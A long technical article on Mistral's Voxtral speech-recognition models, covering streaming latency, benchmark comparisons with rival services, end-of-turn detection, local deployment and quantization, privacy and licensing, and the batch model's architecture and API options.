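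An operator changes the target delay by editing a field in one of the model's configuration files, according to the vLLM recipe for Mistral AI's model; these messages don't include it. All sessions on a server presumably share that value, so an operator who wanted fast captions at 240 ms and corrected ones at 2,400 ms would need to run two instances of the model.

### A latency budget for one word

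How long does a user wait for a word after the speaker finishes it? For a word of n tokens, the schedule described earlier gives

latency = r + τ + 80n + c + d (in milliseconds)

Here r is the time until the current frame ends (40 ms on average), τ is the target delay, c is the computing time for one step and d is the network round-trip time. The term 80n covers the word-boundary token, [W], and the steps between the word's first and last tokens. Liu and colleagues don't report how long a step takes on a server, so the table uses assumed values of 30 ms for c and 50 ms for d. It shows the latency for a one-token word when the client sends audio every 80 ms.

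| | 80 ms setting | 240 ms setting | 480 ms setting | 960 ms setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of the frame (average) | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Target delay | 80 | 240 | 480 | 960 |
| [W] token | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Computing (assumed) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Network (assumed) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 280 ms | 440 ms | 680 ms | 1,160 ms |

A word of four tokens takes 240 ms longer to complete, for a total of 920 ms at the recommended setting of 480 ms. At the 80 ms setting, the first three rows add up to 200 ms, so the average word would miss the "sub-200ms" latency in Mistral AI's launch post even with no computing or network delay.

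The real wait may be considerably longer. *Look Less, Hear Better* reports a median of 1.17 seconds for the 480 ms setting, excluding computing and network time. With the same assumptions for those two, a user would wait about 1.25 seconds, so the wait is best treated as a range from 0.68 to 1.25 seconds.

Faster hardware barely reduces the delay each user sees. Cutting the computing time per step from 30 to 15 ms makes each word appear 15 ms sooner, while lowering the target delay from 480 to 240 ms makes it appear 240 ms sooner but reduces accuracy. A fast GPU is mainly useful for serving more people. Steps take longer when a server handles many streams together, but if they grew from 30 to 60 ms, each user would wait only 30 ms more. If steps took longer than 80 ms, the server would fall behind on every stream.

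### An independent test of streaming services

The budget applies to words in the middle of a speech. For a voice agent, what matters most is how soon the complete text is available after the caller stops talking, because the agent needs it to answer. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026) reports a test of this, with results from 2 June. It uses about eight hours of English from three datasets:

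| Dataset | Recordings | Clips | Total length | Weight | Effect of one missing word per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Speech typical of requests to voice agents | 469 | 250 min | 50% | 1.3 points |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 628 | 119 min | 25% | 3.5 points |
| Earnings22 | Six earnings calls, in pieces of about 30 seconds | About 230 | 115 min | 25% | 1.3 points |

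The last column is an estimate for speech at 150 words a minute. AA-AgentTalk is private, so developers are unlikely to have trained a model on it. The firm corrected mistakes in the public transcripts of the other two sets.

The test software plays the audio to each service in real time, usually in pieces of 20 ms. A separate program, Silero VAD, detects when speech has ended. (VAD stands for voice activity detection.) The software then tells the service to finish its transcript and starts a timer. It scores two texts:

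- The **first partial transcript** is the first text to arrive after that moment. The service may still change it.
- The **first final transcript** is the first text that the service marks as final.

For services that don't accept a signal to finish, Artificial Analysis uses the first final text that arrives within two seconds of the end of speech. If there is none, it uses the first partial text after two seconds, or the last partial text before then if nothing arrives later. All times include network delay. They don't include the time a live agent needs to decide that the caller has stopped speaking, because the timer starts only after the signal to finish.

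These were the results for Voxtral Realtime, which the firm lists under its API name, and some of its rivals. A dash means the announcement includes no figure.

| Model | First partial: WER | First partial: time | Final: WER | Final: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartesia Ink-2, model decides when speech ends | – | – | 3.59% | 0.21 s |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 Realtime | 3.65% | 0.13 s | 3.64% | 0.14 s |
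| Cartesia Ink-2, outside signal | 4.33% | 0.07 s | 3.66% | 0.09 s |
| OpenAI GPT Realtime Whisper | 7.5% | – | 5.1% | – |
| Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime | 9.6% | – | 5.3% | – |
| Deepgram Nova-3 Realtime | 6.69% | 0.06 s | 6.7% | 0.06 s |
| Deepgram Flux | 7.36% | 0.02 s | 7.36% | 0.02 s |

Waiting for the final text improved Voxtral's accuracy more than any other model's. Its error rate fell by 4.3 percentage points, compared with an average of about 0.7 across all the models. Waiting did not change Scribe's accuracy.

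### Why Voxtral's last words are missing

When the speaker stops, Voxtral Realtime hasn't yet written the last words, because their target delay hasn't passed. With a 480 ms delay, a one-token word comes out about 600 ms after it ends, not counting computing and network time. Someone who speaks 150 words a minute says one and a half words in that time. The first partial transcript leaves these words out, and each counts as a deletion.

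A rough check against the datasets supports this explanation. One missing word at the end of every clip would raise the weighted error rate by about 1.8 points, so a gap of 4.3 points corresponds to 2.3 missing words, or about 0.9 seconds of speech. That lies between the 0.6 seconds of Mistral's schedule and the 1.17 seconds in *Look Less, Hear Better*. The calculation assumes that Artificial Analysis used the 480 ms setting, which is likely because it follows each provider's public recommendations. Missing words can therefore account for the whole difference, and the 9.6% error rate isn't evidence that Voxtral misrecognizes one word in ten.

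Services such as Scribe avoid the problem if they send a provisional guess immediately and correct it later, because a guess for the last word is then already available when the sentence ends. Microsoft's newest streaming model works this way, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026). Its first guesses appear a little over 100 ms after the audio arrives, and it revises them as more context comes in.

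For an agent, that word can change the meaning of the request. *Universal-3 Pro Streaming*, documentation from the rival company AssemblyAI, gives the example of "I want to continue", which a system that guesses word by word might take for "I want to cancel". AssemblyAI uses the example to argue for waiting until the caller is silent. A partial transcript from Voxtral could instead end at "I want to", or omit a one-word answer such as "yes". Software that uses Voxtral to control an agent should therefore wait for the final text.

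That wait can be shorter than the target delay. Once the software has a signal that the speaker has finished, it can add the necessary silence itself and process it as fast as the hardware allows. At the 480 ms setting, a last word of one token needs about seven more steps. These would take 560 ms with live silence, but 210 ms if the hardware ran each step in 30 ms.

Artificial Analysis' announcement doesn't give Voxtral's time to final text in seconds, so the per-word median in *Look Less, Hear Better* is still the most direct measurement of the model's delay. Voxtral wasn't among the three fastest models for final text, so it took at least 0.06 seconds. It probably took longer than Ink-2, which delivered more accurate text in 0.09 seconds, because Voxtral would have to run seven consecutive steps in less than 13 ms each to match that time.

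On final text, Voxtral made 46% more errors than Scribe. In Mistral's paper, the gap was only 16% on short English clips at the 480 ms setting. Corrected transcripts may explain part of the difference between these results, because mistakes in a reference transcript add errors to every model's score and make the models look more alike. The choice of recordings also matters, and no model led on all three datasets. The test covers only English, one of Voxtral's stronger languages at short delays, so it doesn't measure how the services compare in the other twelve languages.

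### The standings in October 2026

Several companies released more accurate streaming models within four months of the test. The figures in the table all come from Artificial Analysis' test. Le Fil IA reported them in October, except for Google's August result, which appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5* (2026).

| Model | Final WER | Time after the end of speech |
|---|---|---|
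| Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | 2.5% | 0.13 s |
| xAI Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | 2.7% | 0.49 s |
| Meta Muse Voice Transcribe | 3.1% | 0.16 s |
| Cartesia Ink-2 | 4.0% | 0.07 s |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe Live | 4.0% | 0.40 s |

Microsoft's model also ranked first for the first partial transcript, with the same error rate of 2.5%, as 24/7 Wall St. (2026) reports in *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot*. Voxtral's June error rate of 5.3% is more than twice as high.

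Small differences between the June and October results mean little. Ink-2 scored about 3.6% or 3.7% in June, depending on the mode, and 4.0% in October. The procedure has also changed slightly. In June, all streaming models received the earnings calls in short pieces, but Artificial Analysis now plays the full calls to some services where this suits them better. Neither these small differences nor the new procedure could close the gap between Voxtral and Microsoft's model.

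These standings predate Voxtral Mini Transcribe Realtime 3, which Mistral launched on 20 October as the successor to Voxtral Realtime. Mistral says the new model has a latency of under 500 ms and supports more than 40 languages. That latency may not be comparable with the times in the table, which are measured from the end of speech and include network time. Mistral's earlier latency claim referred to a setting, not a measured wait.

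### Detecting the end of a turn

A new feature in Realtime 3 could shorten the wait more than a lower target delay would. An agent has to decide when the caller has finished, and most systems do this with a silence timer. If the timer is set to 700 ms, every answer comes at least 700 ms late, and the agent still interrupts anyone who pauses for a second. A shorter timer makes the agent respond faster but interrupt more often, and it can split a phone number in two when the caller pauses between groups of digits.

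The original Voxtral Realtime gives little indication of whether a speaker has finished, because its padding token, [P], appears both during a pause for thought and at the end of a request. Developers therefore have to add a separate detector, as Artificial Analysis does in its test.

According to a Mistral technical post, Realtime 3 keeps the causal encoder and the adjustable delay and adds a separate output head for semantic voice activity detection. The software converts this head's predictions into a decision about whether the speaker's turn is over. The model uses both the sound of the voice and the meaning of the words. A falling pitch after "I'd like to book a table for Friday" suggests that the caller has finished, whereas "I'd like to book a table for" is incomplete, however long the silence.

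In a harder case, from the demonstration in Mistral AI's launch post, a caller gives a reference number as "4402... sorry, 4420 1187". A silence timer could end the turn after the first four digits and pass on the wrong number. A model can learn that reference numbers are usually longer, but four digits might also be a complete answer, so the meaning alone doesn't always show whether the caller has finished.

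O'Shei (2026), in *Voice agent pacing needs more than silence timers*, considers turn detection inside the model necessary for responsive agents. He warns, however, that it is less predictable than a silence timer, and that a wrong guess can cut a caller off just before an important detail. A fair comparison of two detectors would therefore need both their delay after the real end of a turn and the share of turns they cut short.

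End-of-turn detection also doesn't remove the delay in the text. In principle, the new head can use the latest sound immediately, but the words still have to wait for the target delay, so the agent may detect that the caller has finished before it has the last word. Mistral says its complete voice agent finishes each turn in under a second. If the last word took 680 ms to arrive, as in the budget above, the language model and the synthetic voice would have about 0.3 seconds left. To stay under a second reliably, the software needs to either process the remaining silence faster than real time or start preparing an answer before the transcript is complete.

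## Running the open weights on one's own hardware

Anyone can run Voxtral Realtime without paying Mistral or sending it any audio, but live transcription needs a fairly powerful computer. The model keeps up with speech on a high-end Mac or a GPU with 16 GB of memory. It fell behind on an older laptop, and no one appears to have published its speed on a phone.

### What Mistral released

Mistral AI offers two copies of the same weights on the download site Hugging Face, one in its own format and one for Transformers, Hugging Face's model library. Users need only one. Each copy is 8.86 GB because the model has 4.43 billion parameters, stored at two bytes (16 bits) each. The remaining files contain the vocabulary and settings. Mistral has also published its technical paper, but not the training data or training code.

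The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. A company that retrains it on its own recordings can keep the result private. Anyone who redistributes the weights must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark any files they have changed. The licence provides no warranty and gives no right to use Mistral's trademarks.

Mistral AI's *Model weights*, a 2025 documentation page, describes Apache 2.0 as permitting use "without any constraints". That is nearly true for a hospital that runs the model on its own server, but a developer who distributes a converted copy must meet the license's conditions. All the converted and compressed versions described below depend on the license's permission to modify and redistribute the model.

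### How much memory it takes

Mistral recommends running the model with vLLM. This takes one GPU with at least 16 GB of memory, according to vLLM's setup guide, *mistralai/Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602*. The weights take up 8.9 GB, and much of the rest goes to the caches. Each stream's caches grow until its attention windows are full, which takes about 11 minutes. The decoder then stores 2,048 numbers for each of 8,192 positions in each of its 26 layers, or about 0.9 GB at two bytes per number. The encoder's cache adds 0.2 GB, bringing the total to about 1.1 GB per stream.

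This limits how many people one GPU can serve. In instructions for its own server software, published two days after the launch, Red Hat lets vLLM use 90% of the GPU's memory and accept up to 16 streams at once. On a 16 GB card, that is 14.4 GB, which leaves 5.5 GB after the weights, enough for five long streams at most. An operator who wants 16 needs a larger card. Red Hat warns that these software images are for experiments, not production.

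Long sessions can also hang or crash. vLLM's guide lists this as a known fault and suggests restarting sessions periodically. One of the two bug reports it cites concerns the removal of old entries from the encoder's cache, which would otherwise soon fill a 16 GB card. Restarting avoids the fault, but the decoder loses its earlier context.

### Smaller versions

Developers can shrink the weights through quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. The developer TrevorJS, in *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime Q4 GGUF*, offers a 2.5 GB version in a common 4-bit format. It divides the weights into groups of 32, and each group shares one scale, s. Instead of the full weight, the file stores a whole number q from 0 to 15:

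weight ≈ s × (q − 8)

If the scale s is 0.01, a weight of 0.034 becomes 0.03 and a weight of 0.036 becomes 0.04. The 32 values of q take 16 bytes and the scale takes 2, so each weight takes an average of 4.5 bits instead of 16.

Other versions are larger because they compress less of the model or use more bits. *Voxtral Mini 4B INT4* is 4.4 GB and compresses the decoder but leaves the encoder and the vocabulary table at 16 bits. It is for the Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board with 8 GB of memory. Handy uses an 8-bit file of 4.73 GB. The machine learning project PyTorch reports 5 to 6 GB for a 4-bit version that runs on ExecuTorch, its software for users' own devices.

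Compression can make the model less accurate. On 647 English recordings from FLEURS, TrevorJS measured a word error rate of 8.49% for a 4-bit version, while Mistral reports 4.90% for the full model. Even at a delay of 160 ms, the full model does better, at 6.46%. Some of the extra errors may come from TrevorJS's program or from different rules for counting errors, because Mistral used other software to measure the 4.90%. A fair test would run both sets of weights in the same program. Until then, it makes sense to test a 4-bit version on one's own recordings before using it.

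### Keeping up with live speech

For live use, a computer has to finish each decoder step in under 80 ms on average. The most detailed measurements come from Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer known online as antirez, who rewrote the software for running the model in C. He tested it on the GPU of an Apple M3 Max, a high-end laptop chip, with 128 GB of memory. A decoder step took 23.5 ms for short clips and an average of 31.6 ms for a one-minute clip. Steps get slower as a recording goes on because the decoder has more stored positions to search.

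Memory speed sets a lower limit on these times. In each step the chip has to read the decoder's 3.4 billion parameters, so

shortest possible step = size of the decoder / memory bandwidth

At two bytes per parameter the decoder is 6.8 GB, and this M3 Max reads 400 GB a second, so reading the weights once takes 17 ms. Antirez's 23.5 ms is fairly close. By the same formula, a device needs at least 85 GB a second of bandwidth to finish a step in 80 ms with 16-bit weights, but only 24 GB a second with 4.5 bits per weight. Compression therefore makes the model faster as well as smaller. In TrevorJS's test, 4-bit weights made the decoder 4.2 times faster.

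Without the GPU, antirez's program took 335 ms per step, about four times too slow for live transcription. The software was as much a cause as the chip, because on the processor the program repeatedly converts the 16-bit weights to 32-bit numbers. Handy's 8-bit version came much closer to live speed on the processor of an older AMD laptop.

The table converts the published results to seconds of computing time per minute of audio. Anything over 60 seconds is too slow for live use. The figures come from antirez (M3 Max), TrevorJS (DGX Spark, a small Nvidia desktop computer for AI work), Handy (AMD laptop) and younghan-meta's *Voxtral-Mini-4B-Realtime-2602-ExecuTorch-Metal* (a Mac with an unspecified Apple chip).

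| Hardware | Weights | Computing time per minute of audio |
|---|---|---|
| DGX Spark | 4-bit | 25 s |
| M3 Max, GPU | 16-bit | 27 s |
| Apple Silicon Mac, GPU | 4-bit | 49 s |
| AMD Ryzen 4750U laptop, GPU | 8-bit | 67 s |
| DGX Spark | 16-bit | 93 s |
| AMD Ryzen 4750U laptop, processor | 8-bit | 100 s |
| M3 Max, processor | 16-bit | Over 250 s |
| DGX Spark, in a web browser | 4-bit | About 14 min |

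The M3 Max and DGX Spark figures are for finished files, and live audio takes more processing. Younghan-meta's Mac processed a 20-second clip in 11.4 seconds as a file and 16.4 seconds as a stream. The table uses the streaming result, which leaves a fairly small margin if the computer is also running a video call.

The results also depend heavily on the program. The DGX Spark is much more powerful than most laptops, yet it couldn't keep up with speech when running the 16-bit weights in TrevorJS's software. In the browser, where the code has less direct access to the hardware, a 16-second clip took almost four minutes. The browser version needs no installation and keeps the audio on the user's computer, but it is too slow to transcribe live speech.

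Local programs can also add delay. By default, antirez's program collects two seconds of audio before it runs the encoder, because each run has a fixed overhead of about 50 ms. This delays each word by an average of one second, which is longer than the recommended target delay of 480 ms. Users can shorten the interval, but antirez advises against going below half a second. If the program falls behind a live microphone, it skips audio to catch up, which leaves gaps in the transcript.

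### Support beyond vLLM

At launch, vLLM was the only supported way to run Voxtral Realtime. Antirez thanks Mistral for the open weights but argues that relying on a partnership with vLLM "limits the model's actual reach and the potential good effects". Because anyone who wanted to understand how the model worked had to find the relevant parts of vLLM's code, he also wrote a short Python version that needs only PyTorch and a few common libraries.

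His complaint was reasonable at the time, but it has become less pressing. Mistral has since added the files for Transformers, and outside developers have adapted the model to several other systems:

| Version | Where it runs |
|---|---|
| MLX | Apple computers, with 4-bit or 16-bit weights and live input |
| ONNX | Programs that read this widely used exchange format |
| Rust | Directly on a computer or in a web browser |
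| ExecuTorch | Linux, macOS and Windows |

The MLX details come from a documentation page with the same title as Mistral's paper, *Voxtral Realtime*. Mixpeek's *Voxtral Mini 4B Realtime 2602 ONNX* lists the ONNX version under the original Apache licence. The quality of these versions varies. Antirez writes that he has tried his program on only a few samples and that it probably needs more work before production use. Mistral AI cautions in its model card that on-device use through ExecuTorch has not yet been thoroughly tested.

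### Phones and small boards

Mistral AI says in its launch post that the model "runs efficiently on edge devices". An edge device is any computer near the user rather than in a data centre, including both phones and workstations. The claim is true for recent Macs with a strong GPU but false for the AMD laptop in the table. There is little evidence for the smartphone use that VentureBeat reported at launch.

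Voxtral Realtime may not be practical on phones. PyTorch lists only desktop systems for it, although ExecuTorch runs on Android and iOS and the project offers Android versions of Whisper and of Parakeet, an Nvidia speech model with 0.6 billion parameters. The reason is probably size, since even the 4-bit version of Voxtral Realtime takes 5 to 6 GB, and a phone also needs memory for its operating system and other apps.

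Tests of a similar model suggest that the fastest phones might just be able to run Voxtral in real time. Software Mansion's *Inference Time* gives speeds for Llama 3.2 3B, a text model about as large as Voxtral's decoder. One compressed version produced between 8.2 and 19.4 tokens a second on four devices, and a fifth didn't have enough memory to run it. Voxtral's decoder has to run 12.5 steps a second, or one every 80 ms, and its encoder needs computing time too. At 17.2 tokens a second, the speed of one of the devices, each decoder step would take 58 ms and leave 22 ms for everything else. Transcribing a long meeting would also drain the battery and heat the phone, which usually slows it down.

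Sanfilippo himself considers the model too big for local use. In many settings he prefers the medium-sized version of Whisper, although he finds it noticeably less accurate and it can't properly transcribe live speech. For dictating a message to a chatbot, a small model that finishes a second after the person stops talking may well be good enough. Voxtral Realtime makes more sense for captions and other uses where people need to read the words during the speech.

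### Privacy and compliance

With a local model, the audio doesn't have to leave the user's computer or the organisation's network. A law firm can transcribe a client meeting without giving the recording to a transcription company, which removes the risk that the company stores it, loses it in a breach or has to hand it to a court. The model also works without an internet connection.

Running the model locally protects only the transcription step. If a voice agent transcribes a call on a hospital's server and then sends the text to a language model in the cloud, the patient's words still leave the hospital. The operator also takes over security work that a provider would otherwise do. In Red Hat's example, the server accepts connections from other machines and the sample program connects without encryption. This is harmless in a test on one computer, but on a hospital network, anyone who intercepted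 the traffic could listen to the patients.

Mistral AI writes in its launch post that both models "support GDPR and HIPAA-compliant deployments" on a customer's own premises or in a private cloud. GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and HIPAA, the American law that protects health information, regulate what organisations do with personal data. Neither law certifies a speech recognition model as compliant. A clinic that runs Voxtral Realtime on its own server still has to control who can read the transcripts and keep them secure. Under GDPR, it also needs a legal basis for the processing and a limit on how long it keeps the data.

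Mistral therefore promises only that a customer can build a compliant system with these models, not that every such system will comply. The wording also refers only to on-premise and private cloud setups, so it doesn't cover Mistral's ordinary API. A clinic that sends patient recordings to an outside service generally needs a contract governing how the provider handles them, called a business associate agreement under HIPAA and a data processing agreement under GDPR. Mistral goes further in its developer documentation, saying that these setups ensure that "your data remains protected". That is too strong, because a badly secured server on the customer's premises can still leak data.

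The sentence also doesn't distinguish between the two models. Customers can install Voxtral Realtime without asking permission, but they need an arrangement with Mistral to install Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 because its weights are closed.

### No open weights for Voxtral 3

Mistral's speech models have become less open over time. The company released open weights for both of its first Voxtral models but for only one of the two in Voxtral Transcribe 2. In March 2026 it released Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model, with downloadable weights. Intelligibberish's *Mistral's Voxtral TTS* (2026) reports that the licence excludes commercial products unless the developer makes a separate arrangement with Mistral.

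Mistral launched Voxtral 3 in October 2026 without releasing its weights. Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, found nothing to download on Hugging Face six days after the launch, and Le Recul reached the same conclusion two days later after checking the licences in Mistral's documentation. The weights still appeared to be unavailable on 1 December, when Mistral AI published its technical post on the new transcription models and released the program that normalises transcripts before scoring. The post describes the models' architecture and links to the weights of the two text models on which Mistral built them, but not to the weights of the speech models.

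Customers can still run Voxtral 3 on their own servers. Mistral AI offers it for "self-deployment" or through an API hosted in the EU, and says that organisations can control where it processes their audio and whether it keeps any. Le Recul notes that Mistral also has American and global access points, so customers who want European processing have to choose it. It adds that European hosting doesn't by itself determine how long Mistral keeps a conversation, and that customers who want to run the whole system themselves have to contact the sales team.

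Self-deployment can therefore offer the same privacy as open weights, since the audio can stay on the customer's servers. But it offers less independence, because the customer needs Mistral's agreement and has to accept its terms, and outside researchers can't freely test, compress or retrain the model as they did with Voxtral Realtime.

Open weights also protect users when a company moves on to a new product. Mistral AI deprecated Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 less than nine months after its launch, and its API customers can't keep a copy. The Apache licence for Voxtral Realtime is irrevocable, so people who have the weights can keep using them as long as they follow its terms. But they won't get the new version's languages and end-of-turn detection unless they add these themselves.

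Anyone who wants a newer model to download has to get it from another company. Bartlett recommends two, both licensed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B covers 30 languages in a 4.7 GB file, and IBM's Granite Speech 5.0 TurboCTC covers seven in less than 1 GB.

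## How the batch model turns a recording into a labelled transcript

Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 almost certainly has three parts: a bidirectional encoder, an adapter and a language-model decoder. This has to be inferred from the models before and after it, because Mistral has published no technical paper on V2 and outsiders can't inspect its weights. *Voxtral*, the company's 2025 paper, describes this architecture for the first generation, which included a transcription-only model called Voxtral Mini Transcribe. In its December 2026 post on Voxtral Transcribe 3, Mistral writes that the new batch models follow the architecture in that paper, and V2 came out between the two.

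| | Voxtral Mini (July 2025) | Voxtral Mini Transcribe V2 (February 2026) | Voxtral Mini Transcribe 3 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Bidirectional | Probably bidirectional | Bidirectional |
| Decoder inputs per second of audio | 12.5 | Probably 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Starting point of the decoder | Ministral 3B, 2024 version | Not disclosed | Ministral 3B, 2025 version |
| Languages | 9 | 13 | 53 |
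| Longest recording | About 40 minutes | 3 hours | 60 minutes |

On FLEURS, V2 and the transcription-only model of 2025 have the same error rates in German (3.54%) and Hindi (10.3%). This also suggests that V2 is a revised model rather than a new design, although similar scores alone are weak evidence about architecture.

### From the whole recording to text

The 2025 models use the encoder from Whisper large-v3. The software computes a spectrogram of the entire recording and cuts it into 30-second chunks. The encoder processes each chunk separately, numbering positions from zero each time. Within a chunk, the vector for "four" in "fourteen" can contain information about "teen", but no information passes between chunks inside the encoder. If "fourteen" falls across a boundary, the decoder has to combine the two halves.

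Splitting the audio into chunks keeps the computation manageable. Each chunk produces 1,500 vectors, so an attention head compares 2.25 million pairs per chunk, or 270 million for an hour of audio. Comparing every vector in the hour with every other would take 32 billion comparisons. A GPU can also process many chunks at once, because none depends on another.

The software pads short chunks with silence, as it does for Whisper, so the encoder does as much computation for a five-second voice message as for half a minute of speech. Mistral tried training without this padding. The error rate on FLEURS barely changed in English but rose by about half a point in French, even though the encoder's weights could adapt, so Mistral kept the padding.

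The adapter then merges every four vectors into one, as it does in Voxtral Realtime. Unlike the decoder of Voxtral Realtime, the batch decoder receives all the audio vectors first and writes the transcript after them:

P(y_1, …, y_n) = Π_k P(y_k | audio, settings, y_1, …, y_{k−1})

Here y_1 to y_n are the tokens of the transcript, and "settings" stands for the options the user has chosen. The decoder takes as many steps as the text requires, so it needs no tokens for "no text yet" and doesn't run out of steps when speech is fast. Each prediction can also use the whole recording, so a surname spelled out at the end of an interview can in principle help the model write it correctly at the beginning.

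A sample response in Mistral's *Audio Transcriptions Endpoints* confirms some of these details for the 2025 model. The service counted 3,264 tokens for a 203-second recording: 635 for the transcript, 4 for the prompt and the remaining 2,625 for the audio. At 12.5 tokens per second, 203 seconds would give about 2,538 audio tokens, but 210 seconds, the next multiple of 30, gives exactly 2,625. Anyone who still has the usage figures from a V2 request could check the same way whether V2 also pads its audio.

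### Control tokens

The same decoder can write plain text or a transcript with speakers and times. In Voxtral Transcribe 3, special tokens in its input select the format. This is the order of the sequence:

| Part of the sequence | Function |
|---|---|
| Start token | Opens the sequence |
| Audio vectors | Represent the recording |
| Context token and a list of terms (optional) | Suggest spellings |
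| Repeat token | Asks for a transcript of the audio |
| Language-output token (optional) | Asks the model to identify the language |
| Timestamp token (optional) | Asks for the start and end of each speaker's turn |
| Speaker token (optional) | Asks for speaker labels |
| Language token | Names the language; either the user or the model supplies it |
| Text | Contains the transcript, with any labels and times |
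| End token | Closes the sequence |

When a user requests speaker labels, the API puts the speaker and timestamp tokens into the sequence before the decoder starts. In training, the optional tokens appear in the input but don't count towards the loss, so the model learns to respond to a speaker token without learning to produce one. V2's API has options for speakers, timestamps, language and context terms as well, so V2 probably uses similar tokens, but Mistral hasn't confirmed this.

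The repeat token dates from the 2025 models, which Mistral trained on two kinds of examples. Some paired audio with its transcript, and others paired it with the text of whatever came next in the recording, which taught the model to follow a conversation. A model trained only on transcripts transcribed well but could barely answer spoken questions, while one trained only on continuations answered well but had a word error rate of nearly 60%. Mistral therefore trained the chat models on equal amounts of both, with a token marking the task in each example. It trained Voxtral Mini Transcribe and Voxtral Transcribe 3 only to transcribe, and very likely V2 too.

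Because the speaker labels are part of the text, the model identifies who is talking as it writes the words. Traditionally, a separate program handles diarization. The baseline system in *CHiME-6 Challenge* (2020), a paper on a competition to transcribe recordings of several people, first detects speech, then computes a vector for the voice in each stretch and groups similar vectors together. Its developers also set the number of speakers to four for every session. A decoder like Mistral's has to infer the number of speakers, but it can use the words as well as the voices. For example, a question and its answer usually come from different people.

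The language token makes little difference to accuracy in the new models. In Mistral AI's October test on 45 FLEURS languages, stating the language changed the average error rate by 0.1 points for both versions of Voxtral Transcribe 3 and by 1.1 points for Whisper.

### How Mistral trained Voxtral Transcribe 3

Voxtral Transcribe 3 comes in two sizes. The decoder of the Mini version began as Ministral 3B, and that of the Small version as Mistral Small 4, a much larger text model. According to Mistral AI, a larger starting model helps with medication names, places and well-known people, presumably because it has met more of them in text. Mistral trained the encoder, adapter and decoder together in four phases:

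1. **Pre-training**, the longest phase, exposes the model to a wide variety of recordings.
2. **Long-context training** doubles the length of the sequences that the model can handle. It uses YaRN, a method that rescales the way a language model represents position.
3. **Cooldown** lowers the learning rate during a short period of training on high-quality examples.
4. **Preference training** corrects specific faults. The method, offline direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of outputs prepared in advance and makes the better one in each pair more likely relative to the worse one.

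The second phase may explain the 60-minute limit of the Mini version. An hour of audio takes 45,000 positions, and its transcript takes roughly 12,000 more at 150 words a minute. The 2025 models had room for 32,000 positions. If Mistral started from that number, doubling it would leave just enough room for an hour of audio and its transcript.

Mistral doesn't specify which faults the preference training corrected. When it used a related method on Voxtral Small in 2025, the model's answers to spoken questions improved, but its average word error rate on short English clips rose from 6.31% to 6.50%. That is a reason to keep this phase narrow. It is unknown whether V2 went through any of these phases.

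### One request and its output

Willison's blog entry on the launch includes a complete request to V2 to transcribe a recording of a talk about pelicans. The table explains the request's fields and adds `language`, which he didn't use.

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | `voxtral-mini-latest` | Selected V2 at the time |
| `file` | The audio file | Supplies the recording |
| `diarize` | `true` | Turns on speaker labels |
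| `context_bias` | `Datasette` | Suggests the spelling of a name |
| `timestamp_granularities` | `segment` | Asks for the start and end of each segment |
| `language` | Not set | Would tell the model which language to expect |

The response contains the full text, the language, a list of segments and usage figures. Willison also shows the transcript of the same file on Mistral's test page, where each segment has its times and a speaker icon. These are three of the segments:

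| Start | End | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 6:31 | 6:33 | And it's one of the coolest things. |
| 6:36 | 6:39 | Where right where the bluffs are steep. |
| 6:51 | 6:53 | They're unable to catch food. |

The segments on the page last from 2 to 11 seconds and don't always match sentences. "Where right where the bluffs are steep" continues the thought from the previous segment, but the model gave it a capital letter and its own line. It also kept the speaker's false start. A transcript like this works well for finding a passage in the audio, but an editor would want to join some of the segments before publishing it.

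Speaker labels are anonymous. The model can mark two turns as belonging to the same person, but it cannot identify that person by name. According to Mistral's current documentation, developers using Voxtral 3 can supply reference clips of people's voices, and the service then replaces the anonymous labels with known speakers. Mistral's guide to V2 does not describe this option.

### Names and technical terms

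Context biasing helps with words that a model would otherwise misspell. For example, the name of Datasette, software that Willison created, sounds almost like "data set". Including the name in the decoder's input makes the model more likely to choose that spelling when the sound fits both.

V2 accepts a list of up to 100 words or phrases. A full list adds little computation. If each phrase takes four tokens, the list takes 400 positions, the same as 32 seconds of audio. Mistral has optimised the feature for English and calls support for the other 12 languages experimental, so a French hospital should test it before using it for drug names.

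The example list in Mistral's *Offline Transcription*, the guide to V2, isn't a good one to copy. Its 17 terms for a farewell speech by Barack Obama include "democracy" and "refugees", which any current model can spell. Proper names such as Joplin, a town in Missouri, are more sensible choices, but Mistral's first-generation model had already written "Joplin" correctly without a hint. The example does show how to enter a phrase, with underscores between the words, as in "farewell_address".

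A context list can also cause errors if the model writes a listed term that nobody said. A fair test should therefore count how often the model inserts listed terms wrongly as well as how often it gets them right. Mistral's launch post gives neither figure.

Voxtral Transcribe 3 accepts free text as well as single terms. For example, a user could write that the recording is a consultation about heart disease instead of listing every drug that might come up.

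### Timestamps, long files and overlapping speech

V2 can give a start and end time for each segment or word. Subtitles need these times, and so does software that lets a user click on a word to hear it. Mistral doesn't explain how V2 times each word. The timestamp token in Voxtral Transcribe 3 gives times for each speaker's turn, which is less detailed than timing each word.

V2 users can't combine timestamps with the `language` setting, so anyone who needs timestamps has to rely on the model to identify the language. This is unlikely to matter for a clear hour-long interview, but it could matter for a short clip or a conversation that switches between languages.

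A single request can contain up to three hours of audio. On Mistral's test page, users can upload ten files of up to 1 GB each. Three hours of speech fits within the file limit as an MP3, but not as uncompressed CD-quality stereo, which takes about 1.9 GB.

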